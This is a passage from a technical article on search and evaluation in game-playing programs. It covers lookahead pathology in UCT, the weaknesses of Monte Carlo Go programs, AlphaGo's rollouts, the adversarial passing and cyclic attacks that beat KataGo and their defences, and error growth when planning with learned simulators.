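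At a critical rate of 1, UCT's accuracy fell below its starting level for every exploration constant, number of moves per position and evaluator tested. At 0.9, the decline appeared mostly in games with many moves per position and searches with a large exploration constant. At 0.5, it almost disappeared. In the extended version of their paper, Nguyen and Ramanujan found the same decline at a critical rate of 1 in games 200 and 2,000 plies deep. With true values in place of the imitation scores, accuracy still fell when the exploration constant was large.

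Minimax had similar trouble at critical rates of 0.7 and above, so averaging isn't the only possible cause of the effect. UCT also showed little or no decline in P-games, an older kind of artificial game in which the designer assigns a win or loss to each ending independently of the others.

To see whether high critical rates occur in chess, Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled positions 10 and 36 plies into games, about 20,000 for each combination of depth and playing style. They took the sign of a 20-ply Stockfish search as the true result and counted the moves that reversed it. The critical rate was above 0.9 in 40–50% of the positions. Later in the game, most positions had rates below 0.1 or above 0.9.

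These figures probably overstate how easily one mistake loses a chess game, because the method does not account for draws. In an even position, the best move might keep a slight advantage while every other move gives a slight disadvantage. The method then records a critical rate of 1, although every move may lead to a draw. The result still makes the artificial games more plausible as a model of sharp positions, where one mistake does lose.

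### Comparison with exploiting a learned evaluator

A planner that falls into a trap looks much like one that exploits a learned evaluator. In the level-5 chess position, UCT valued a forced loss at −0.066, which is 0.93 too high. The program contained no learned model, and it scored every checkmate correctly when a simulation reached one. The value was too high because UCT averaged the opponent's winning reply with weaker replies that a competent opponent would never play.

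A value network that misjudges a kind of position needs better training or a search deep enough to expose the error. For a shallow trap, however, the program can find the refutation from the rules alone by checking every reply, as Baier and Winands' program did.

Lookahead pathology and over-optimisation both make decisions worse as search increases. In over-optimisation, the chosen plan's score keeps rising, whereas in the pathology that Nguyen and Ramanujan analyse, the averages of good and bad moves converge and accuracy falls towards that of random guessing. A perfect evaluator would prevent over-optimisation, but their theorem shows that it would not prevent this pathology. When a planner gets worse with more search, checking how its scores change can therefore help distinguish the two problems before concluding that the evaluator is at fault.

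### From artificial trees to real tasks

The artificial games omit some of the errors that make learned evaluators risky. Nguyen and Ramanujan drew each position's score independently, so an error in one position did not carry over to its neighbours. A network that misjudges one encircled group of stones may misjudge it in thousands of related positions, and the error can lead the search to any of them. These experiments can't show how often that happens. They also assume that the final result is always right, which excludes tasks where a bad answer can pass the final check. Finally, an opponent makes half the moves in these games, but a program planning a proof or a delivery route has no opponent.

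It is also uncertain whether lookahead pathology affects real games at useful search budgets. In Mancala, Ramanujan and Selman found that a deeper minimax search always played significantly better than a shallower one. *AlphaViT* (2024) includes a test of plain MCTS in Connect Four with 10 to 6,400 simulations per move. The Elo rating of MCTS rose steeply up to 1,600 simulations, then almost stopped rising, but play didn't clearly get worse. Using 3,200 simulations gave no improvement, and 6,400 added about 30 points, which corresponds to winning about 54% of games.

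Nguyen and Ramanujan left the question of real games open, and no direct test seems to have appeared by late 2026. They advise anyone who uses UCT to first plot its performance against search effort. Other researchers are still trying to combine averaging with minimax. *Ancestor Based α β Bounds for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2024) adjusts the exploration term with the kind of bounds minimax programs use to skip irrelevant moves. This significantly raised win rates in Breakthrough and Mini Shogi, a small version of Japanese chess.

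Kong and colleagues used exact solvers to check how well programs with learned evaluators played Connect Four and Chomp. Ordinary AlphaZero-style training produced strong players that didn't reliably make perfect moves. AZAL, a version with additional training signals, played full games of Chomp perfectly on a 10-by-11 board and came close on a 9-by-10 board, but it remained imperfect in Connect Four. Better training removed many of the mistakes, so averaging in the search can't have been their only cause.

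## Tests of Go programs that evaluate by random playouts

From 2006 until AlphaGo appeared in 2016, the dominant Go programs used tree search with playouts to the end of the game. They remain the largest body of evidence on planners that rely on real outcomes. The rules of Go provide an exact simulator and determine the winner, so when such a program misjudged a position, either its playouts were misleading or it had not searched enough.

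Go programs that used random playouts became much stronger than traditional ones. Gelly and Silver (2011), in *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go*, put the best-known traditional programs at about 1,800 Elo on a 9-by-9 board. MoGo and Crazy Stone, which used playouts, had reached 2,500 by 2007, and Zen had reached 2,700 by 2010. According to Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, the best programs were level with top professionals on the 9-by-9 board by the end of 2013, but still needed about four handicap stones (free moves at the start) on the full 19-by-19 board.

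More search made the programs stronger, but each doubling helped less than the one before. On the full board, MoGo with 2,000 simulations per move won 90.5% of its games against a copy with 1,000. It won 58.5% when it had 512,000 simulations and the copy had 256,000.

### The rules that matter here

The players take turns placing stones on empty points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. White moves second and gets extra points, called komi, as compensation. The empty points next to a connected block of stones are its liberties, and the opponent captures the block by filling the last of them. A block with only one liberty left is in atari.

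An eye is an empty space that one side's stones completely enclose. The opponent can never capture a group with two eyes, because it would have to fill both at once. Even in the simplest playouts, players usually aren't allowed to fill their own eyes, since otherwise the game might last a very long time.

### Two safe groups

In July 2010 the program Fuego played several professionals in Barcelona. In one 9-by-9 game, Fuego played Black and built a wall through the middle, while Ping-Chiang Chou established a white group on each side. Both groups could easily make two eyes, and Chou considered the game over by move 12. Fuego kept estimating its chances of winning at close to 50% for another thirty moves.

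Huang and Müller tested for this weakness in *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go*. They call a group "safe" if it survives reasonable play but may easily die in a playout, and "solid" if it rarely dies even in a playout. They made 15 positions in which White has two safe groups and Black is to move but losing. They also made two easier versions of each position, each with one of the groups made solid.

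The difficulty comes from multiplying probabilities. Suppose that each white group survives 60% of playouts, independently of the other. White needs both, so White wins only

$$0.60 \times 0.60 = 0.36$$

of the playouts, and Black's estimated chance in a lost position is 64%. If one group were solid, the estimate would be 40%. To bring the 64% down to 30%, the playouts would have to keep each group alive about 84% of the time.

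The estimate would also be corrected if the tree search settled both fights, but Huang and Müller chose positions in which Fuego's tree search could mostly settle one fight but not both. They ran each program with 1,000 to 128,000 playouts, doubling the number each time, and counted a position as solved if the program estimated Black's chance of winning at or below a threshold of 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5. Seven programs could output their estimates.

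Most of the programs failed more than half of the positions even at the threshold of 0.5. At 0.3, Fuego solved none with any number of playouts, and Gomorra solved one. Most programs did much better when one group was solid. Zen did best by far and solved most of the hard positions. Zen's developers had not published its techniques, but they described its playouts as slow and full of Go knowledge.

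Black has already lost all these positions, so the optimism does harm only earlier in the game, when the program chooses an opening because it overestimates its chance of killing one of the groups. Huang and Müller say this often caused Fuego's problems as Black. Every playout ended with a correct score, but Fuego's evaluation still overrated the plans it selected.

A person can settle the two fights separately and combine the answers. A full-board tree search has to work through both in every branch, and it can't reuse its results for one fight when the other changes. Capturing races, in which two groups try to fill each other's liberties first, cause a similar problem. A player can fill eight liberties in $8! = 40{,}320$ orders, which are often all equivalent. People count the liberties instead. Couëtoux and colleagues wrote in 2013 that no program of this type could reliably distinguish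 a race that needed an immediate move from one already decided.

### Seki and simulation-bound positions

The second test used seki, a stand-off between opposing groups that share their last liberties. Whichever side fills a shared liberty first loses its stones, so good players leave the area alone and both groups live. In a playout without special rules, one side eventually fills a shared liberty and the other captures its stones, so the result depends on which side made the mistake.

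Huang and Müller collected 33 such positions with White to play and at least one winning answer, which could be a pass. The best scores over all search sizes were:

| Program | Positions solved, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Zen | 33 |
| Steenvreter | 33 |
| The Many Faces of Go | 32 |
| Aya | 32 |
| Crazy Stone | 30 |
| Fuego | about half |

Fuego's playouts contained no knowledge of seki, while most of the other top programs used a lot of Go knowledge. Extra playouts helped only slightly, except in Aya, which solved 32 instead of 27 when given 128 times as many. GNU Go, a traditional program, solved 29.

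Huang and Müller call a position *simulation-bound* if a better playout policy can handle it but more search alone will fail. They suggest seki and capturing races as examples. If the playouts omit the crucial move or regularly misplay it, the correct result reaches the root of the search tree far too late. In a *search-bound* position, a better policy isn't enough, and the program needs a stronger search to find an unusual move, such as filling its own eye.

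The distinction applies only at practical search budgets, because by the convergence theorem a large enough tree would solve every one of these positions. The researchers built the positions to cause trouble, so the tests don't measure how often such positions come up. Similar Go positions may usually have similar values, which would help random play rank moves, but in a seki a single stone can decide the game.

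Averaging over weak replies overrates a threat that has only one good answer, as it does with traps in chess. According to Couëtoux and colleagues, programs therefore played their threats too early and lacked them later in a ko. In a ko, the rules forbid an immediate recapture, so a player has to make a threat elsewhere first.

### Did opponents aim for these positions?

According to the University of Alberta's match page, *Barcelona, 2010*, every game Fuego lost there involved several simultaneous evaluation errors, such as the problem with two safe groups. Fuego did well as White, beating Chou in one game and reaching a won position against a stronger professional. Its games as Black were one-sided from the opening.

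The professionals could have reached the wall with a white group on each side through ordinary good play, without setting a trap, since Huang and Müller describe it as a frequent opening on the small board. Zen lost six straight small-board games to professionals in November 2012, and Couëtoux and colleagues don't attribute those losses to any particular weakness.

No match report seems to describe a player deliberately exploiting positions that playouts misjudge, though this may have happened without being recorded. The clearest deliberate attempts came from researchers who designed test positions. The later cyclic attacks on neural-network programs, by contrast, aimed to win whole games.

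### Blunders inside a playout

A playout can contain terrible moves and still end with the right winner. Two blunders, meaning moves that reverse the result of the game, cancel out, so the playout is right whenever the number of blunders is even. In *Analyzing Simulations in Monte Carlo Tree Search for the Game of Go*, Fernando and Müller tested whether playout policies that preserve the correct result more often also make the search stronger.

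One rule at a time was removed from Fuego's playout policy, and each version played 100 games against itself. A move counted as a blunder if it changed a player's estimated chance of winning from above 75% to below 25%. With the full policy, 3.0% of moves were blunders, and 72 of the 100 games had an even number of them.

Without the rule that rescues stones in atari in its policy, the search won only 18.2% of its games against the original, even though blunders fell to 2.1% of moves and 85 games had an even number of blunders. Across all versions, Fernando and Müller found no appreciable correlation between blunder counts and the search's strength.

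Part of the explanation is that their games began from an empty board, whereas playouts begin at the edge of a search tree. Another part is that blunders come in runs. In one position, a single point inside White's eye space decides whether White's group makes two eyes. Go players call Black's killing move there a nakade. Without a special rule for nakade, both sides repeatedly miss the point, and each move played elsewhere reverses the result. The number of distracting moves available then determines whether the number of blunders is odd or even.

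Counting lost points worked better. Fernando and Müller took 56,968 positions from real games between programs and estimated the komi that would make the game even before and after each legal move. The full policy lost an average of 4.5 points per move, and random play lost 7.5. Policies that lost fewer points tended to give stronger searches, though the relationship was loose. The estimates came from Fuego's own search, so they may be wrong in exactly the positions where its playouts are misleading.

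### Stronger policies that made the search weaker

Gelly and Silver (2007), in *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT*, found that a policy that plays better does not always give better playouts, although many programmers had assumed it would. They trained a policy by having a program play against itself on the 9-by-9 board. With little randomness added, it beat MoGo's handwritten playout policy by a margin of over 90%. They then used each of these policies, and uniformly random play, for playouts in a tree search with 5,000 simulations per move.

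| Playout policy | Games won against GNU Go |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 8.9% |
| Trained | 9.4% |
| Handwritten | 48.6% |

The trained policy was hardly better than random play. Gelly and Silver also ran 1,000 playouts from each of 200 positions whose values they had labelled by hand. The trained policy's averages were never nearly as accurate as the handwritten policy's, however much randomness Gelly and Silver added. They suggest that each policy produces its own selection of games, and that the averages are less accurate when this selection is skewed towards unlikely outcomes.

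### Balance

Silver and Tesauro (2009), in *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing*, made this idea exact. Let $V^*(s_t)$ be the value under best play of the position after $t$ moves, and let the error of the next move be

$$\delta_t = V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

A policy is strong if its individual errors are small. It is balanced if its errors cancel on average. Over a complete playout all the intermediate values drop out of the sum, which leaves

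$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \delta_t\Big] = V^\pi(s) - V^*(s)$$

The right-hand side is rollout bias. A policy that never errs has no bias, but the stronger of two imperfect policies may well have more bias than the weaker one.

Silver and Tesauro illustrate this with an artificial game of 100 moves that starts even. In one version, both players are strong, but one loses an average of 0.1 points per move and the other 0.2, so after 50 moves each the average result is wrong by 5 points. In the other version, both players lose 0.5 points per move, and the average result is correct. Single playouts by these weaker players have a standard deviation of about 5 points, but the average of 30 playouts has a standard error of only 0.9.

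They then trained policies for Go on 5-by-5 and 6-by-6 boards. Simulation balancing adjusts a policy until the average result of its playouts matches a target value for each training position, which in this case came from deep searches by Fuego. Other policies learnt to win games by reinforcement learning or to imitate expert moves. To choose a move by playouts, the program ran 100 from each legal move and picked the one with the most wins. It built no tree. The Elo ratings on the 6-by-6 board were:

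| Playout policy | Playing directly | Choosing by playouts |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 0 | 970 |
| Imitation of expert moves | 569 | 1,047 |
| Reinforcement learning, 10,000 games | 531 | 1,104 |
| Reinforcement learning, 100,000 games | 850 | 1,023 |
| Simulation balancing | 658 | 1,301 |

Further reinforcement learning raised the policy's own rating by 319 points but lowered the rating of the search that used it by 81. The balanced policy played worse on its own than the longest-trained one, but search with the balanced policy was 278 points stronger, which corresponds to winning about 83% of games.

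Huang, Coulom and Lin (2010), in *CG2010 Simulation Balancing*, made the method work on a 9-by-9 board in Erica, a strong program that supplied its own target values. Results elsewhere were mixed. Couëtoux and colleagues mention reports that reducing playout error sometimes weakened the program, and handwritten rules were still common in strong programs in 2013.

Balance also takes more than giving both players the same skill. In the test with two safe groups, White has to defend both while Black has to succeed against only one, so equal error rates favour Black. Balancing also fits the playout policy to target values, so the average result of its playouts resembles the output of a learned evaluator. Each playout still ends in a real win or loss, but the average may be badly wrong in positions unlike those used for training.

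### AlphaGo with and without rollouts

AlphaGo evaluated positions with both rollouts and a value network, which allowed a direct comparison. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) cite Huang and Müller's work as evidence that rollouts often evaluate positions inaccurately. They kept their rollouts fairly simple and put more effort into the value network.

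The rollouts chose moves using a policy trained on 8 million positions from human games, rather than uniformly at random. This policy predicted an expert's move 24% of the time, compared with 57% for AlphaGo's main policy network. It took 2 microseconds to choose a move, while the network took 3 milliseconds.

For each new position, the program combined the value network's estimate $v$ with the result $z$ of one rollout:

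$$V = (1-\lambda)\,v + \lambda z$$

The standard version used $\lambda = 0.5$. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 made the program rely only on rollouts, and setting it to 0 made it rely only on the value network. Silver and colleagues tested all three versions with the main policy network, and again with a simpler pattern-based policy. Each program had five seconds per move on the same type of machine.

| Evaluation | Elo with the policy network | Elo without it |
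|---|---|---|
| Both, mixed equally | 2,890 | 2,077 |
| Rollouts only | 2,416 | 1,457 |
| Value network only | 2,177 | 1,655 |

With the policy network, the mixed version won 95% of its games against the rollouts-only version and 99% against the version with only the value network. Rollouts alone beat the value network alone in 61% of games, fewer than the 80% expected from their ratings.

The advantage of rollouts over the value network is surprising, because the value network's error on positions from human expert games was consistently lower than that of an average over 100 rollouts. The search may have favored positions that the network overrated, which expert games would rarely contain. If so, the value network should have done worse without the policy network, because a search with poorer guidance should reach more strange positions. However, when Silver and colleagues removed the policy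 network, the value network outperformed rollouts.

Some of the differences in rating may reflect how many evaluations each version could make, because the versions used the hardware differently. Rollouts ran on ordinary processors and the networks ran on graphics chips, so adding rollouts to the version with only a value network drew on processors that would otherwise have been less used. Without the policy network, the value network also had all eight graphics chips instead of six.

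### Whether the two evaluators erred in different places

Silver and colleagues call the value network and rollouts complementary. The network estimates the outcome of games between strong players, which would be too slow to simulate, while rollouts give the exact outcome of games between weaker, faster players.

As with an ensemble, mixing the two evaluators reduces only the errors they don't share. The mixed version was 474 points above the better single evaluator, so many of their errors probably differed, even if extra computation accounts for part of the gain.

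The ratings don't show which positions each evaluator got wrong. Running both on the positions with seki and two safe groups would have been more informative. When only one evaluator is wrong, averaging the two equally removes only half of the error. If rollouts give Black a 64% chance in a lost position and the network correctly gives 0%, the program's initial estimate is still 32%.

AlphaGo Zero dropped rollouts the following year. DeepMind described its method as more powerful than those of earlier versions, but the program also learnt entirely by playing against itself, took only the stones on the board as input, and combined the policy and value networks in one. Its success shows that a strong enough network can do without rollouts, but not whether removing them made the program better. Removing them also left AlphaGo Zero without an estimate whose errors came from a source other than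 the network.

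## Attacks on Go programs that evaluate by neural network

Since AlphaGo Zero, the strongest Go programs have evaluated unfinished positions with a neural network alone. KataGo, the strongest publicly available one, searches much as AlphaZero does, using one network to both propose moves and estimate values. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained two programs solely to beat KataGo. One stops winning once KataGo searches a few dozen positions per move, but the other still wins most games when KataGo searches ten million.

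### Training a program to beat KataGo

The attackers could play only legal moves. They could run KataGo's network on any position, but they didn't use its weights. Anyone who downloads the program has at least this much access. The network stayed fixed and did not change in response to its losses.

The attacking program, or adversary, trained by playing against KataGo instead of itself. It started from a network with random weights and learnt only from its own moves. In its tree search, it drew the opponent's replies from KataGo's policy network, which predicts KataGo perfectly when KataGo plays without search. A much slower version ran a full KataGo search for every simulated reply.

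A program that loses every game learns slowly, so the adversary trained first against old versions of KataGo, then against newer ones as its win rate rose. In the later stages of training for the second attack, KataGo also searched more, using up to 131,072 visits per move.

Both adversaries are bad at Go. One of the researchers, an amateur, beat both, and the second adversary ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level, after more than 2,300 games on a public server. KataGo with search is stronger than the best professionals, so the adversaries' wins against it can't come from general skill.

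### The passing attack

A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. Human players then agree which stones are hopeless and remove them before counting. The computer rules in these games mostly skip that step, so a few stray enemy stones can stop a large area from counting as territory.

The adversary encloses one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo could easily capture them. KataGo passes as though it had already won. The adversary then passes too and wins, because its corner counts and most of KataGo's area doesn't.

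This attack worked in 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted a win by an average of 134.5 points after KataGo's last move on the board, when KataGo was one pass away from losing by 86. KataGo had trained on these rules, and Wang and colleagues had switched off the options that make it pass more like a human. The adversary's network, which had trained on the real results of such games, predicted the score to within about 2 points.

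The researchers stopped the attack by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games. But the rule created a new weakness in seki, where the right move may be to pass. The modified KataGo had to fill a shared liberty and lose its stones, and another adversary learnt to set up such positions.

### The cyclic attack

Training against the modified KataGo produced a different adversary, which also beats the original KataGo. This adversary builds a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it with a closed loop of stones. It then slowly encircles the loop and captures it, which decides the game.

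In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, the encirclement began at move 74, and KataGo could have saved the loop at any time before move 189. Someone who had played for a few months might have found the saving moves. In such games KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until late in the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

Training this adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, far more than the first adversary needed. A version trained with 7.6% as much already won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. KataGo surpasses the best human players at about 128 visits per move.

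People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong player, learnt it from the adversary's game records and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine free moves at the start, and beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

### How the attacks respond to search

| Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
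|---|---|---|
| Passing | no search | 100% |
| Passing | 8 | 15.3% |
| Passing, simulating KataGo's search | 8 | 87.8% |
| Passing, simulating KataGo's search | 16 | 8% |
| Cyclic | no search | 100% |
| Cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Cyclic | 1 million | 82% |
| Cyclic | 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from 50 games each, so the true rates could be from about 69% to 91% for the first and 58% to 84% for the second. Search clearly weakens the cyclic attack, but these samples are too small to measure how much the increase from one million to ten million visits helped.

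The passing attack probably fails so quickly because a premature pass has a refutation one move long. The adversary passes, the game is over, and the rules declare a loss. Suppose six of KataGo's simulations go through the pass. Four return the network's value of 0.99 and two reach the end of the game and return −1. The average for passing is then

$$\frac{4\times 0.99 - 2}{6} \approx 0.33$$

while ordinary moves still average about 0.99. The network is as wrong as before, but two real results are enough to change the move. When the adversary simulated KataGo's search, it could pick positions in which eight visits missed the danger. With 32 visits or more, the attack stopped working altogether.

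In a cyclic game, nearly every simulation stops at an estimate from the network because the end of the game is much too far away to reach. The analysed game went on for another 109 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the loop. The search can correct the network's mistake only by reaching positions where the capture has happened or is about to happen, which the network evaluates correctly.

Wang and colleagues tested whether more search helps KataGo on ten positions from games it had lost with 1,600 visits per move. Each position came from the last point at which KataGo could still have won. It chose a correct move in two of them with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000 and eight with 500,000. These results are better evidence that search helps than the win rates are, because KataGo might win more games with extra search for other reasons. The adversary assumes an opponent without search,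 so it might predict KataGo's moves less well, or KataGo might happen to form fewer loops.

Those positions came from an early version of the adversary, which had trained against KataGo using at most 256 visits. In that version's wins, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it. With later training, the gap grew to 8.4 moves in the final version's wins against KataGo with ten million visits. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it chose a losing move in all five.

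A billion simulations could cover about 13 candidate moves at each of eight steps if the program spread them evenly. But the policy network determines which candidates get visits, and the value network scores nearly every position in the sequence as close to a certain win. So the search can miss the refutation even when its tree is deep enough to include it.

If AlphaZero's network is only a cache for the search, as Branwen argues, a deeper search should expose the network's errors. It did so in eight of the ten earlier positions. But ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, so a billion would take more than four days, and even that wasn't enough for the last five positions.

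Two other attacks on programs of this kind also weakened when the programs used search. Wang and colleagues report that Timbers and colleagues (2022) developed a similar training method, approximate best response, to measure exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent could gain against a program beyond the result of perfect play. Any particular adversary gives a lower bound on exploitability. Their adversary won 90% of games against a copy of AlphaZero without search and 65% when the copy used 800 visits. Estimates of that copy's strength range from the level of the top 300 human players to slightly above all of them.

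Lan and colleagues (2022) instead added two carefully chosen moves to the board. KataGo then played badly with fewer than 50 visits, although its own 800-visit search estimated almost the same chance of winning as before. The network also receives the recent moves as input, and in this experiment those moves implied that KataGo had just chosen a strange move itself. An opponent in a real game can't arrange that, so the experiment is better evidence of errors in the network than of ways to beat the program.

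### Groups that form a loop

David Wu, KataGo's creator, proposed an explanation in the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay about the attack. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mostly passes information between neighbouring points. To count a group's liberties, the network could pass a running total along the stones, with each stone adding the liberties next to it. This works for a group shaped like a line or a tree, but in a closed loop the total returns to its starting point and the network counts the same liberties again. A loop with six liberties might seem to have 12 or 18, and so look safe.

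The correct method must track which liberties it has already counted, so it is harder to learn. Wu estimated that large loops whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, too few to make the extra complexity worthwhile in training. Wu was more than 70% confident that this combination of network design and rare examples was the main cause.

The essay had suggested that this explanation was incomplete, because KataGo solves other problems with liberties inside a group. Wu replied that those problems have no large loop. When Wu edited misjudged positions to cut the loop open but left the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement consistently disappeared. Wang and colleagues got the same result with edits as small as changing the colour of one stone, which hardly affected the real state of the game. These tests show that the loop causes the error, but not that the network double-counts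 liberties.

A common test for whether an eye is real may also fail on loops. Wu describes the test in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview published in March 2026. It looks at who controls the four points diagonal to the eye. In a shape called the two-headed dragon, a looping group has two eyes that fail this test, yet the group can't be captured.

Other programs share KataGo's weakness. The cyclic adversary trained only against KataGo, but it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Wu also ran these two programs and a third, MiniGo, on test positions by hand, and all three badly misjudged loops. An ensemble of the networks of all four programs would therefore probably make the same error.

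### Training against the attacks

KataGo's defence began in December 2022, with about 0.08% of its training games starting from cyclic positions that Wu had selected by hand. Each game ran to a real result, so the network learned from whether the loop had survived. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network using only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and its win rate rose to 47% when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 17.5% (7 wins in 40 games) when it used 100,000.

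In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. One was nine rounds of training an adversary against KataGo and then KataGo against the adversary. The other replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which distant points on the board can exchange information directly. They trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table also includes a figure from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, for the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits.

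| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Games the defended program lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 network | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Cyclic positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic, larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
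| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't use a loop, KataGo gives away two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can capture one back. But the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. The attack becomes less effective as KataGo searches more, which is expected because the refutation is only a few moves away and the search applies the rules exactly.

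Defending against a known attack took fairly little computation. In the nine-round experiment, the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as the defence, and the final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries with modest search, but it failed against small variations on them. The ninth adversary put a smaller group inside the loop, which makes little difference to a human player. Training it took 26% of the computation used for the program it beat.

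The transformer result counts against part of Wu's explanation because it shows that the error does not require a convolutional network, a possibility Wu had left open from the start. *Adversarial policies in Go* rates the transformer program just below superhuman strength at 32,768 visits. With 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. Tseng and colleagues mention a hybrid of the two designs that handled cyclic positions better but was still vulnerable. They suspect that self-play causes the error, because a program that plays only against a copy of itself may never meet the positions that would correct it.

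In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that after training on more examples, KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. Wu still considers the problem unsolved, because the size of the loop, the number of liberties, the types of eye and any ko fights combine in too many ways to cover with examples. This supports Byrnes's doubts about relying on further training to correct a value network.

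KataGo has also released transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, says they misread complicated fights less often at the same number of visits, but doesn't mention loops. Given what happened to the earlier transformer program, the new design alone isn't a good reason to expect immunity.

### Whether playouts would have exposed the capture

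All the programs in these experiments relied on networks, so what a program with random playouts would have done is a matter of inference.

A program that evaluated positions by random playouts probably wouldn't have made this particular mistake so confidently, because playouts apply the capture rule exactly, whether or not a block forms a loop. Once a loop can no longer be saved, many playouts should end with its capture, so the average playout result is unlikely to stay above 99% until just before the capture.

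Playouts would also be more likely to rank the moves correctly while the loop could still be saved. Suppose the loop's survival decides the game, and the loop dies in 40% of playouts after an ordinary move but only 10% after a move that protects it. The program estimates its chances of winning at 60% and 90%, respectively, so it protects the loop. A network that estimates 99% for both moves gives the search no basis for preferring one over the other.

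Still, a 60% estimate is badly wrong if the ordinary move loses by force. A loop and the stones around it are often in a capturing race, and playout programs played capturing races poorly. AlphaGo used both evaluators. In a program like that, the large gap between the network's 99% and the playouts' 60% might have been more useful than their average, as a sign that the position needed more search.

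Playouts would not help against the passing attack. They usually continue until hardly any sensible moves remain, and by then KataGo's side would often have captured the scattered stones. A playout after a premature pass would therefore tend to end in a win for KataGo. The error has to be corrected in the search tree, where the adversary can pass and end the game at once.

In another position, random playouts would probably do worse than the network. Wang and colleagues constructed a board on which Black has a row of separate groups and can always win by connecting two of them whenever White plays between them. Missing a single reply loses the game. When KataGo played itself from this position, Black lost 40% of the time. In a random playout, Black would have to hit on the right connection repeatedly among many legal moves, so Black would almost always lose despite starting from a winning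 position.

An adversary trained against a playout program would also search for that program's weaknesses, and might find them in positions like those with seki and two safe groups. It might not need to exploit them, because playout programs were weak enough on the full board to lose to ordinary good play.

### The opponent's search and the planner's own

KataGo and the delivery planner in the earlier example both relied on a learned evaluator that overrated a position. The delivery planner found the closed bridge through its own search. In KataGo's case, an opponent trained for up to a million games to find the errors, and then beat it.

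KataGo's search contributes to its defeats by leaving the loop undefended, because the network rates other moves just as highly. But KataGo rarely gets into such positions by itself, partly because its search uses the same network to simulate the opponent. The network rates the loop as safe, so the moves that would surround it look pointless and get few visits. People had used KataGo for years to play and analyse games before these researchers found the attack.

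The win rates therefore measure how KataGo does against an opponent that has studied it, not how often it chooses badly in normal play. They also don't carry over directly to planning problems without an opponent, where nobody is trying to lead the planner into rare positions.

A planner without an opponent can reach positions it overrates by itself, because no other player can keep it out of them. The adversaries needed real wins to learn which of KataGo's errors they could exploit, whereas such a planner needs only a high score from its own evaluator to choose a plan.

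## Experiments with planning in learned simulators

KataGo computes the result of each move exactly from the rules of Go. No set of rules exactly determines how traffic will move or what will happen when a robot arm picks up a mug, so a planner for these tasks needs a simulator that engineers have built or trained. A plan that succeeds in the simulator may fail in the real world.

Random rollouts remove the need for a learned estimate of the value of unfinished positions, but they make a planner more dependent on its simulator. A rollout to the end has many more simulated steps than a search that stops early, and each step is a prediction that could be wrong.

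### How errors grow along a rollout

Suppose a model predicts where a robot's hand will be after each step, and each prediction is wrong by up to 1 centimetre. The next prediction starts from the wrong place, so the total error depends on what the task does to small differences. If each step multiplies a difference by at most $L$, and each prediction adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the error after $h$ steps is at most

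$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{h-1})$$

| $L$ | Largest error after 10 steps | Largest error after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 cm | 10 cm |
| 1 | 10 cm | 50 cm |
| 1.1 | 16 cm | 11.6 m |

$L$ is below 1 for a ball rolling into a bowl and above 1 for a pole balanced on its end. The table assumes that the error per step stays at 1 centimetre, which is optimistic for a learned simulator. As the simulated hand drifts from its true position, it may enter situations that the training data didn't cover, where even single-step predictions are less accurate.

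The planner then favors plans whose rewards the simulator overestimates. Suppose it compares 1,000 plans that are all truly worth 0, and the simulator's reward prediction at each step has an error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the plans last one step, the highest predicted value will be about 0.32. If they last 25 steps, it will be about 1.6 when the errors are independent across steps, and about 8 when each plan has the same error at every step.

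Fresh rollouts removed this kind of inflation when the simulator was exact, because they replaced a lucky result with a typical one. In a learned simulator, rerunning the winning plan repeats the same errors, so the plan still looks good, and only a trial outside the simulator can reveal the errors.

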